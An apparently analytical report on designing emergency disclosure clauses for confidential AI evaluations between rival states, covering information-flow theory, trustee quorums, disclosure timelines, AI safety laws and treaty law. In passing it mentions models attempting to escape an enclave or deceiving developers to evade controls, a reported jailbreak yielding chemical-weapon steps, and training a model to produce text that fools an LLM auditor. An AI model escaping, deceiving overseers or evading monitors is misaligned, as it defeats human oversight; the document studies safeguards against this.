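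This works only if a program can tell whether a run belongs to E. The policy can define E as "answers that the agreed grading code flags", but "a workable weapon plan" is not yet precise enough for a program to check. The code will flag some harmless answers and miss some dangerous ones, and a danger that nobody foresaw will fall outside E.

The parties could instead let people decide whether a run is alarming. The output then depends on their decision as well as on x, so State A can no longer predict when the enclave will release the extra information. State A still knows that people can release at most g(x).

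### Delimited release

State A must also be sure that the code for F reveals nothing beyond f and g. Sabelfeld and Myers gave an exact test for this in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*. The traditional standard of secrecy, *noninterference*, requires that secret data have no effect on what an observer sees. Even a password check fails it, since an observer who sees a guess rejected learns that the password is something else. *Delimited release* lets a program reveal only the expressions its programmers have named, called escape hatches. A program passes if the observer cannot tell apart its outputs on any two sets of inputs that look the same to the observer and give every named expression the same value. A simpler way to think about this, from *VERONICA* (2020), is to assume that the observer already knows the named expressions and ask whether the run reveals anything more.

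Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a program that may reveal a company's average salary. If two employees earn 2 and 3, the observer learns the average, 2.5, but not who earns more. A dishonest programmer could first copy one employee's salary over the other's, so that the released "average" is that employee's exact pay. Sabelfeld and Myers call this a laundering attack, and their test rejects it. State B could try something similar by writing code that overwrites the model's answers with a weapon plan whenever the model has more than 100 layers, so that the alarm reveals a fact about State A's design. Sabelfeld and Myers block such attacks with an automatic check that forbids a program from changing any data a named expression depends on before releasing that expression. The check also rejects some harmless programs, and their proof that it works covers only a small programming language,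 much simpler than the code of a real evaluation.

Their model treats every named expression as released, so it cannot express an emergency clause that allows a release only under certain conditions. If the policy named g(x) by itself, code that released g(x) after a harmless run would pass. The two states can solve this by naming the whole alarm field, which equals g(x) when x is in E and "none" otherwise. Two harmless runs then have the same named value, so code that described them differently would fail. *A Dependently Typed Library for Static Information-Flow Control in Idris* (2019) describes another solution, in which programmers build escape hatches that code can use only when a stated condition holds.

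A transcript contains both states' secrets, because State A's answers also reveal State B's questions. *Decentralized Delimited Release*, by Magazinius, Askarov and Sabelfeld, extends the test to owners who distrust each other. Each owner lists what it would release, and the program may reveal only what all of them permit. If State A would release an alarm's domain, and State B would release the domain and the question number, only the domain leaves the enclave.

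Alarms, like labels, reveal more over repeated runs. If State B could change the alarm threshold between runs, it could find any score from 0 to 1,023 in ten runs by checking whether the alarm went off each time. The parties should therefore fix E for a whole series of runs.

### The parts of a clause

A clause needs at least seven parts. The wording below is one possibility for the State A test.

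| Part | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Agreed code flags a workable weapon plan, a cyberattack that could kill people, or an attempt to leave the enclave |
| Who decides | The code sends the alarm; State B may also declare an emergency; a panel of five decides whether anyone sees more |
| Content | One of four values: none, biological, cyber, other |
| Recipients and order | Both governments and a neutral body at the same moment; scientists or people under attack after a panel vote |
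| Deadlines | State A confirms receipt within 24 hours and reports what it has done within seven days |
| Review | Neutral experts examine the evidence within 30 days |
| Penalty | State B loses a deposit if the experts find that it declared an emergency without good reason |

State B knows its own questions and can infer more from a label than State A can, so it might declare an emergency without seeing a transcript. The trigger and the decision-maker determine how often the clause is used, and the content disclosed and its recipients determine how much each use harms State A.

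An emergency clause should require the recipient to acknowledge the message, and should specify who to contact next if no acknowledgement arrives, because a named recipient may ignore it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a way around its model's safeguards. The email included redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply.

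Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something close to an emergency clause in the confidentiality agreements that AI companies ask researchers to sign. The agreements would still cover harmful answers and full prompts, but would let researchers notify other developers whose models have the same weakness, as well as governments. Under their longer-term plan, an independent clearing house would tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues also want developers to coordinate on flaws that carry over between systems, and are designing a standard report form that would help a developer reproduce a flaw. Rival developers could adopt the form for emergency alerts, but each extra field would increase the information an alert reveals.

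### Code or a panel

Medical researchers have long dealt with secrets that someone may have to break for safety. In many drug trials, the patients, doctors and sponsor are not allowed to know how the treatment groups compare until the end, because knowing could bias the trial. A small independent committee, usually called a data monitoring committee, reviews the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it.

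Some trials give the committee numerical thresholds for stopping. The protocol *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, for a bowel cancer trial, ends the study after the first 80 patients if fewer than half of the experimental group complete the planned surgery, or if major complications are at least 20% higher in that group. The steering committee still makes the final decision, but it must inform the ethics committee if it does not follow the monitors' advice.

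Others rely on judgement. The WOMAN trial tested a drug for severe bleeding after childbirth on about 20,000 women. According to Shakur, Roberts and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of tranexamic acid on the risk of death and hysterectomy*, the trial's committee could reveal results early only if they proved beyond reasonable doubt that the drug was harmful or beneficial, and if the news would substantially change what doctors prescribed. The second condition resembles the requirement that someone be able to do something useful with an emergency disclosure. Shakur and colleagues wrote that no purely mathematical rule could define the standard of proof, but suggested that the difference between the groups should generally be at least three standard errors, which chance alone produces about once in 370 looks at the data. By 2016 the committee had looked at the data seven times without recommending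 an early stop.

The protocol for a British trial of drugs to prevent blood clots, *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*, sets numerical limits for stopping the trial if the treatment seems ineffective, but the committee does not have to follow them. It leaves any decision to stop for safety entirely to the committee's judgement.

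In an AI evaluation, code is fast and predictable, and it shows the transcript to nobody. A panel can recognise a nerve agent that code written to grade biology would miss, but only if State A lets the panel's members read secrets. The two states could use both, letting code send the small alarm and requiring a panel vote for anything larger. In most runs nobody would then see the transcript, but an unforeseen danger that the code missed would still go unnoticed.

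The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the American drug regulator, contains several rules that such a panel could copy. The members agree to a written charter before they see any results, and ideally before the trial begins. The charter sets the quorum, who may attend each part of a meeting, and who may read the reports. Once the committee has seen the comparative results, it does not help redesign the trial, and it gives the sponsor only the data needed to act on a recommendation. The FDA also accepts weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm than because of benefit. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, adds that a protocol should name who makes the final decision.

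The FDA's conflict-of-interest rule is harder for rival states to follow. Under it, committee members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. A comparable rule would exclude officials of both State A and State B, the people each government would most like to appoint.

### Sealed evidence and a quorum

A panel can examine evidence only if some survives the run. The enclave's memory key disappears at shutdown, so the program has to encrypt the transcript under a separate key and store the encrypted copy outside the enclave. It should also sign a hash of the transcript so that nobody can later substitute a different one.

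The separate key can be divided so that no single person can open the evidence, using a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. To require three of five trustees, the program chooses a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each trustee one point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the key. Two points are compatible with every possible key, so two trustees together learn nothing about it.

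A quorum protects against individual mistakes. Suppose each trustee votes to open the evidence in 90% of real emergencies and 5% of other cases. If they judge independently, at least three of the five will vote to open it in about 99% of real emergencies and only 0.1% of other cases. But trustees appointed by rival governments may simply follow orders. If each state appoints two trustees, State A's may always refuse and State B's may always agree. The one neutral trustee then decides, and the evidence is opened in 90% of real emergencies and 5% of other cases. If each state appoints one trustee and three are neutral, State B's trustee needs two neutral votes, and the figures become about 97% and 0.7%. The number of neutral trustees therefore matters more than the size of the quorum, and finding three that both governments accept may be the hardest part of the negotiation.

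Keeping sealed evidence also creates a risk of theft that deleting it would avoid. To limit this risk, the trustees could destroy their shares on an agreed date. A more cautious design ties the key to the approved program on one chip, so that the transcript can be read only inside an enclave running that program. The panel would ask agreed questions, such as whether the plan involves a virus, and receive short answers. However, if the chip failed, the evidence would be lost.

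### Deadlines that run by themselves

Computer security has the most experience with timetables for publishing dangerous findings. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports each flaw privately to the maker and publishes the details later. From 2021 it gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix. When attackers were already using a flaw, the deadline was seven days. Google's reason is that every further day lets attackers break into more devices. It acknowledges that a week may be too short to repair the software, but expects it to be enough to publish advice, such as to switch off a service.

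Project Zero also releases information in stages. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) describes a short notice that the team began publishing within a week of each report, giving only the maker, the product, the report date and the deadline. For example, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a report about Apple's macOS Frameworks made on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Outsiders learn that a problem exists but not what it is, much as they would from an alarm that named only a domain.

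Project Zero rarely extends its deadlines. Project Zero (2019), a list the team has since updated, counts 10 extensions in 2,103 cases, about 0.5%. One of these cases, the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, took 216 days. The team says its consistency has made companies act faster, and reports that one company's response time fell by 40% over seven years.

Project Zero tightened its rules in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that AI has made it much quicker to find and exploit flaws, and that the team now finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year. The old policy required negotiating with makers over questions such as whether a flaw was really fixed, and these negotiations were becoming unmanageable. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, reports that the team will now publish at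 the deadline whether or not a fix exists. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that the period will shrink to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic (2026), in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, announced a similar cut three days after Project Zero's announcement, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

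State A and State B could copy Project Zero's automatic timetable. If State A does not report what it has done within seven days, the matter goes to the panel without needing anyone's consent, so State A gains nothing by stalling. The last stage has to be different, because Project Zero ends by publishing the technical details, and nobody should ever publish a weapon plan. Publication helps Project Zero's users protect themselves and puts pressure on the maker. The clause should instead send almost the same information to more recipients as time passes.

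### What an alarm would mean

Suppose 5% of the models State B tests are dangerous, and the code raises an alarm for 90% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the others. In 1,000 runs, 50 involve a dangerous model and produce 45 alarms. The other 950 produce 19 false alarms. That makes 64 alarms, a rate of 6.4%. Since 45 of them are genuine, an alarm raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 70%.

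The alarm does not go off in the other 936 runs, five of which involve dangerous models. Silence therefore lowers the probability that State A's model is dangerous from 5% to 0.5%, so State B learns something about the model even without an alarm. State A has to consider this when it decides whether to accept the clause, although it may be glad to share good news about its model.

Suppose State B may also declare an emergency itself, and does so falsely in 10% of the runs without an alarm. This adds about 94 declarations per 1,000 runs. If recipients cannot tell these declarations from the code's alarms, they see an emergency in 15.8% of runs, and the probability that such a run involves danger falls to 29%.

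| | Code alone | With State B's false declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an emergency | 6.4% | 15.8% |
| Probability of danger after an emergency | 70% | 29% |
| Probability of danger after silence | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| State A's expected gain | 3.6 | −5.8 |

The last row applies the earlier participation condition. Taking part is worth 10 to State A and each disclosure loses it 100, so it accepts a disclosure risk of up to 10%. It would join if only the code could declare an emergency, but not if it expected State B to abuse the clause this often. It would tolerate false declarations in at most about 3.8% of quiet runs.

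Revealing less in each alarm solves only part of this problem. If the harm to State A from each disclosure were 20 instead of 100, State A would join even if 15.8% of runs had an emergency. But the probability of danger after an emergency would still be 29%, and governments might begin to ignore the warnings. Labeling each message as coming from the code or from State B could help, because State B's false declarations would then not discredit the code's warnings.

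These results also assume that 5% of models are dangerous, and nobody knows the real figure. If only 1% were dangerous, an alarm from the same code would mean a 31% chance of danger. The parties should publish the code's error rates and let recipients apply their own estimate of how many models are dangerous.

### The same message after every run

If the enclave sent an extra message only in an emergency, anyone watching the network would know about the emergency without reading the message. Encryption hides a message's content but usually not its length or timing. The enclave should therefore send every recipient an alarm field after every run, always with the same length and at the same point in the procedure, and with the value "none" when nothing is wrong. It should also seal a transcript of fixed size for every run, because sealing transcripts only for runs with an alarm would reveal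 which runs those were.

A compulsory field also makes suppression visible, because a missing message means that something has failed and the parties need to find out why. Without the field, silence could mean either that the run was harmless or that the host blocked the warning.

People's behavior can also reveal that an alarm has been raised. If the panel meets only in emergencies, a spy can detect one by watching its members' travel. Data monitoring committees avoid this by meeting on a schedule, and the FDA suggests that their report can be a single sentence recommending that the trial continue. State A's reaction is harder to hide. Silvanovich notes that attackers can now work out a software flaw almost immediately from the patch that fixes it, and an outsider who sees State A suddenly withdraw a model could make a similar inference.

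### Appeals against an alarm

State A will want to contest a false alarm without revealing its secrets. A design called an "auditor in a box" includes a procedure for this. An openly available language model runs inside an enclave and checks private data against instructions that both sides have signed. If the model flags something, the party concerned has a fixed period to appeal. It can make a minimal correction to the data, such as fixing a typing error that caused the flag, and run the check again. Or it can propose a second question whose answer would show that the flag was a mistake, for example by confirming that a suspicious name belongs to an internal product. Both kinds of appeal take place inside the enclave, under instructions that both sides have approved.

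A dishonest party could keep submitting small changes until one got past the auditor. The enclave therefore records every appeal in a permanent public log, with a brief description of each successful one. Readers of the log could then spot a suspicious pattern, such as forty rejected attempts, that would not be apparent from a single correction. The design has a working prototype, but nobody has yet tested it against someone seriously trying to defeat it.

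The procedure assumes that a party has exonerating evidence exactly when the flag is wrong. This is plausible if the flag comes from a misread name, but much less so if it concerns a weapon plan. To show that a plan would fail, State A might need to run laboratory experiments, which would be dangerous and might violate the treaty against biological weapons. Each answer to an appeal also reveals at least one bit of information, and the wording of the log entries can reveal more. The parties should therefore cap the number of appeals and choose the wording of the entries from a fixed list.

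The auditor is also vulnerable because its language model is openly available. State A could practise on a copy until it found text that made the auditor overlook a weapon plan, then train its own model to produce that text. To counter this, the design uses several approved auditors, and the enclave chooses one at random for each run, so that a trick has to work on all of them.

Both governments should receive the first alarm before any appeal, because people could die during a delay and the alarm contains so little information. The appeal can then determine whether the panel opens the evidence and whether anyone else is told.

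### A price on using the clause

A penalty for using the clause can also discourage State B from making false declarations. In a 1992 model of central banking by the political economist Lohmann, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and it incurs a penalty if it dismisses the banker. In normal times dismissal is not worth the penalty, so the public can rely on low inflation. In an extreme crisis dismissal would be worth it, and the banker, who knows this, does what the government wants. Lohmann later argued that the political penalty for overriding such an institution is neither zero nor infinite, and depends on whether the institution's audience cares enough to punish the override.

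*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) applies similar reasoning to trade agreements. Governments cannot predict how strongly their own industries will demand protection. An escape clause lets a government suspend a promise for a time without breaking the agreement, as long as it makes a concession in return, such as lowering another tariff. If the required concession is too small, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little, but if it is too large, they abandon the agreement when a severe shock comes. In the paper's mathematical model, the two governments choose a moderate concession, and the clause makes the agreement last longer. Rosendorff and Milner also argue that many trade agreements would have been politically impossible without an escape clause.

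The analogy is weaker here because a government that protects its steel industry gets most of the benefit itself. State B, as with an override, may gain little from a warning that mainly saves foreigners. Suppose State B would gain 20 from declaring a false emergency but only 15 from declaring a true one. A fixed penalty for using the clause would have to be above 20 to deter false claims and below 15 to allow true warnings, so no fixed penalty can do both.

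The review afterwards can solve this if State B pays the deposit, D, only when the experts find the declaration unjustified. Suppose the experts reject 80% of false declarations and 10% of true ones. A false declaration then costs State B 0.8 × D on average, and a true one costs 0.1 × D. The deposit deters pretexts if it is above 25 and still allows true warnings if it is below 150. But if the experts rejected only half of the false declarations and 40% of the true ones, D would have to be both above 40 and below 37.5, so no deposit would work. The deposit therefore depends on an accurate review, which in turn depends on sealed evidence.

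The policy can also set stricter conditions for larger disclosures. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) studies a system in which governments may set tariffs freely below an agreed cap, but can exceed it only by going through a burdensome check of their circumstances. Similarly, State B could be free to send a limited number of one-bit alarms but have to convince the panel before releasing anything more. The policy could also require a waiting period between uses of the emergency clause. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) considers such a period for governments that use a trade agreement's escape clause. In evaluations, a waiting period could silence State B during a second real emergency, so it should never apply to alarms that the code raises.

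Finally, using the emergency clause has to be less burdensome than the alternatives. Rosendorff and Milner point out that governments often restrict imports by accusing foreign companies of selling too cheaply, because this is less burdensome than using the official escape clause. State B's officials would similarly choose between declaring an emergency and leaking the finding to a newspaper. If a declaration puts a deposit of 100 at risk and an anonymous leak risks nothing, some of them will leak, and State A will lose the limits on content and recipients that made the clause acceptable.

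## Laws that permit or require disclosure whatever the policy says

A release policy binds only the parties that agreed to it. Even if they promise each other confidentiality, a legislature can require one of them to report a danger, and in some places they cannot stop an employee from reporting it. These laws mostly concern companies and their contracts. An agreement between two governments falls under treaty law instead, which excuses a breach only in narrow circumstances.

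For the company setting, suppose Company A owns the model and an outside nonprofit evaluates it under a confidentiality agreement. The nonprofit's staff read the model's answers and find a workable plan for a biological weapon. Nobody has used the plan yet.

### Reporting duties in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but its audit requirement starts a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier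 AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

The California, New York and Illinois laws all require the developer to report a "critical safety incident" to a state agency. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. None of the three laws requires an outside evaluator to report anything.

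The weapon plan would not count as an incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. An escape attempt during a biology test might therefore count, but one during a test designed to provoke escapes would not. Company A could report an attempt only if it knew about it.

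The labels may be harder to keep secret than the plan. When a developer with annual revenue above $500 million deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part. If Company A counts the confidential test among those assessments, it must summarise the result. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Giving a model to an evaluator does not count as deploying it, so this duty begins only when Company A offers the model to others for use.

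A developer also breaks these laws if it makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. In California, Company A could face a penalty of up to $1 million for telling the public that tests had found little danger when it knew about an escape attempt.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out a large gap in the Californian law, which does not require companies to report a specific and substantial danger that has not yet become an incident. The training threshold also limits the law's reach, since in January 2026 the institute knew from public information of only two developers above it, OpenAI and xAI.

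### Employees, contractors and evaluation firms

Some of Company A's staff may report a danger even if the company itself is allowed to keep it secret. Under SB 53, a developer may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents a "covered employee" from telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. The listed causes of such an incident include expert-level help with a biological weapon. Company A therefore could not use the release policy to stop its safety staff from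 reporting the plan.

Illinois gives covered employees the same right and also lets them report to the state's emergency management agency. Neither provision protects a report to a newspaper or a foreign government.

The nonprofit's staff have no such right. SB 53 was changed to remove contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that evaluation providers get no protection from retaliation, even for helping a government investigation. A 2025 bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees, but SB 315 does not, although the people left out may be the first to see a danger.

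In all three states, members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the agency. The nonprofit could do this after an incident, but these laws don't protect it if Company A then sues for breach of contract.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts included whistleblower protections and outside audits. The governor signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

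The state's general whistleblower law partly fills the gap. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* protects employees who tell a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Employees must first try to tell the employer and give it a reasonable chance to correct the problem, unless the danger is imminent and serious or they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence. The law also covers individual contractors who do not employ anyone.

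A freelance biologist whom Company A hired to read the answers could therefore report the plan. The nonprofit could not rely on this law, because it is an organisation with its own employees. Its staff would also have difficulty, even if they read the same transcript as the biologist, because the law protects reports about an employer's activities and their employer is the nonprofit.

### The European rules

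The European Union's AI Act also requires developers that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The definition of a serious incident again depends on harm, such as death, serious damage to health or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so it doesn't cover an unused weapon plan.

The EU protects individuals more broadly than the United States does. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, self-employed people and anyone who works under the supervision of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier, which would include the nonprofit's staff if Company A had engaged the nonprofit. It also protects the organisation they work for against retaliation, such as the loss of a contract. A person who reasonably believes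 that a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and Article 24 prevents any agreement from waiving these rights.

But the directive protects reports about breaches of EU law, and a dangerous answer in a test is not in itself a breach. The staff would have a stronger case if Company A put the model on the market without taking the steps the AI Act requires against systemic risk. They would normally have to report to an authority and give it three months to act, or six in some cases, before going public. They could go public at once if they reasonably believed the breach posed an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

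The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, contains something closer to a safe harbour for evaluators. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to take legal action against independent evaluators of models on the market who meet certain conditions, such as following the company's disclosure policy. That policy may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The code allows a longer delay when publication would materially increase the risk, as publishing a weapon plan obviously would.

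### Trade secrets

Company A might sue the nonprofit for revealing a trade secret as well as for breach of contract. A 2016 US law gives individuals immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The EU's trade secrets directive of the same year protects someone who reveals "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. The EU exception isn't limited to individuals, so the nonprofit itself could rely on it.

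Neither exception fits the weapon plan well. Company A may have broken no law and done nothing wrong by building a model that turned out to be dangerous, especially if it submitted that model for testing. The American immunity also covers liability under trade-secret law but does not mention breach of contract. The nonprofit could still argue that a court should not enforce a contract to keep a mortal danger secret, since American courts can refuse to enforce a promise when public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. But it would not find out whether that argument worked until after Company A had sued.

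| Law | Who must report | Does it protect an outside evaluation firm? | Can a contract remove the duty or right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer | No | No, for the developer and covered employees |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | No | No |
| New York whistleblower law | Nobody; it protects reports | No, only some individual contractors | Not stated |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | No | No, for the developer and covered employees |
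| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Developer | Its staff, and the firm against retaliation, for breaches of EU law | No |
| US trade-secret immunity | Nobody; it protects reports | Its individual staff, for suspected violations of law | Not stated |
| EU trade secrets directive | Nobody; it protects disclosures | Yes, for misconduct or illegal activity | Not stated |

### Financial auditors and a client's crime

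Financial auditors also read a company's secrets at its invitation, and American law sets out what they must do if they find a crime. FindLaw's *Greater Use of SEC Enforcement Tool Against Accounting Firms Has Important Consequences* traces the rule, Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, to a reform of 1995. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, brought its first cases under it in late 2000. The U.S. Code gives the order of steps:

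1. An auditor that comes across signs of an illegal act works out whether one is likely to have occurred and how it would affect the company's accounts.
2. As soon as practicable, it informs management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. The auditor reports its conclusions to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure would justify resigning or departing from the standard audit report.
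4. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may resign instead of continuing the audit, but it still has to send the report.

If the board received the auditor's report on a Monday, the company would have to notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday. If it did not, the auditor would have to send the SEC the report by the end of Wednesday. The SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send the report, but nobody can sue the auditor privately over its findings. Resigning does not end the auditor's duty, so a company gains nothing by driving the auditor out.

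The procedure has two weaknesses as a model for AI evaluation. The earlier steps have no fixed deadline, so management can cause a long delay before the board receives a formal report. Also, only an illegal act with a material effect on the accounts triggers the procedure, so an auditor that discovered a lawful but extremely dangerous product would have nothing to report under Section 10A.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' standard on non-compliance with laws and regulations (NOCLAR), which took effect in July 2017, is less strict and broader in scope. An auditor first tries to understand the matter, then raises it with management and, where appropriate, the client's board, and advises them to correct it. If their response is inadequate, the auditor considers further steps, including telling an authority even when no law requires it. In exceptional cases, when the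 auditor has reason to believe that an imminent breach of the law would cause substantial harm to investors, creditors, employees or the public, the auditor may tell an authority immediately. The standard does not treat such a disclosure as a breach of the auditor's duty of confidentiality.

A professional standard cannot give an auditor immunity in court, however, and NOCLAR does not permit disclosures that the law forbids. Under NOCLAR, auditors should consider whether legislation offers them credible protection before disclosing. Section 10A offers firm protection, but only in a narrow set of cases. NOCLAR permits disclosure in many more, though the auditor bears the legal risk.

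Illinois will introduce audits of large AI developers in 2028 under SB 315, but the act does not provide for the auditor to approach the state if the developer ignores a grave warning. The auditor must receive all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, and its fee may not depend on the result. However, the developer may require confidentiality and forbid the auditor to take notes or copies. The auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send that version to the state.

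*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "targeted safe harbors" for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. It also aims to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. Legislators could combine these safe harbors with the sequence in Section 10A. An evaluator with reasonable grounds to believe that a model posed a grave danger would first tell the developer's board. If the developer did not notify a named government body within a day or two, the evaluator would have to do so in confidence, and could not be sued over the report.

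The trigger would have to be danger instead of illegality, and danger is harder to judge. With immunity, the evaluator would also face few consequences for a mistaken report. Requiring the recipient to keep reports confidential limits the damage from such mistakes. The protection should cover only the report to that recipient, so that an evaluator that sent the weapon plan to a newspaper would still face a lawsuit.

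### When a treaty partner breaks its promise

State A and State B have no common legislature to write such a rule, and many domestic laws would not apply to them. In New York and Illinois, for example, a "frontier developer" must be a person or a nongovernmental organisation, so the definition excludes a government that trains its own model.

If the release policy is part of a treaty, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the main rules on ending or suspending that treaty. Article 60 covers *material breach*, which means an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one entitles the other to terminate the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part.

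This gives State B little help with the weapon plan. State A promised to submit a model for testing but did not promise that the model would be safe, so the plan is not evidence of a breach. State A would commit a material breach if it secretly submitted a weaker model or tampered with the enclave to block an alarm. State B could then leave the treaty, but Article 65 requires three months' notice except in cases of special urgency.

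Leaving the treaty might not free State B to talk about earlier tests. Under Article 70, unless the parties agree otherwise, termination releases them from further performance but does not affect rights already created by performing the treaty. State A would argue that it has such a right to the secrecy of past results. The policy should state in advance whether secrecy survives termination and for how long.

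State B could also consider a *countermeasure*, an otherwise unlawful act that a state uses to make another state stop a violation. Countermeasures must be proportionate, and states should as far as possible choose ones that let them resume their obligations later. Disclosing a secret can't be undone, so State B would do better to suspend payments or withhold its own models from testing.

### Changed circumstances and the Danube dams

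Two other doctrines look more promising for a state that has found something terrible. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty because of a *fundamental change of circumstances*. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations.

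*Necessity* excuses a breach without ending the treaty. Article 25 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility sets the conditions. The breach must be the only way for the state to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if the obligation rules out the plea or if the state contributed to the situation.

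The International Court of Justice examined both doctrines, as well as material breach, in *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped most of its work in 1989, citing dangers to the river's ecology and to Budapest's drinking water. Czechoslovakia went ahead with a substitute scheme on its own territory. Hungary declared the treaty terminated in May 1992, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river that October.

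The court accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest but rejected the plea of necessity. The dangers were uncertain, and the court held that "imminent" means much more than possible, though a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Hungary also had other ways to protect itself, such as treating the water, and it had helped bring about the situation by asking first to slow the project down and later to speed it up. The court noted that a state is not the sole judge of whether the conditions for necessity are met.

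The court also rejected Hungary's argument based on the end of communism, the project's poorer economic prospects and new environmental knowledge. It found that these changes had not radically transformed the treaty's obligations, and that the parties had foreseen new knowledge, because the treaty provided for adapting the project. Hungary could not rely on material breach either, because Czechoslovakia did not violate the treaty until it diverted the river, five months after Hungary's declaration. The court also held that the diversion was unlawful and too severe to count as a countermeasure. The treaty remained in force, and the court told the two sides to negotiate.

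### The same tests for State B

State B's plea of changed circumstances would almost certainly fail. The states set up the test to find dangerous capabilities, so they can hardly claim they did not foresee finding one. A detailed emergency clause would weaken the plea further, just as the Danube treaty's provisions for new knowledge counted against Hungary. State B might have a better argument if the model did something neither side had considered, but it would still have to show that the discovery transformed the remaining obligations.

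Necessity fits better, but whether the plea would succeed depends on the facts. The lives of State B's citizens are clearly an essential interest, and a pandemic is a grave peril. Imminence is harder to establish. The earlier illustration put the chance of an attack within a year at 0.5%, which is a possibility in the court's sense but probably not an imminent peril. If State A had already released the model and State B knew of a group using it, the peril would be much closer to the court's standard.

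State B would also have to show that disclosure was the only way to avert the danger. If it could warn State A in private or use an emergency clause, it would not meet this condition until those steps had failed. A short message to vaccine scientists might leave State A's essential interests intact, while publishing the transcript could reveal military secrets and help an attacker. Necessity would therefore justify the same kind of limited disclosure as the moral case for a warning, but State B would need to be more certain of the danger.

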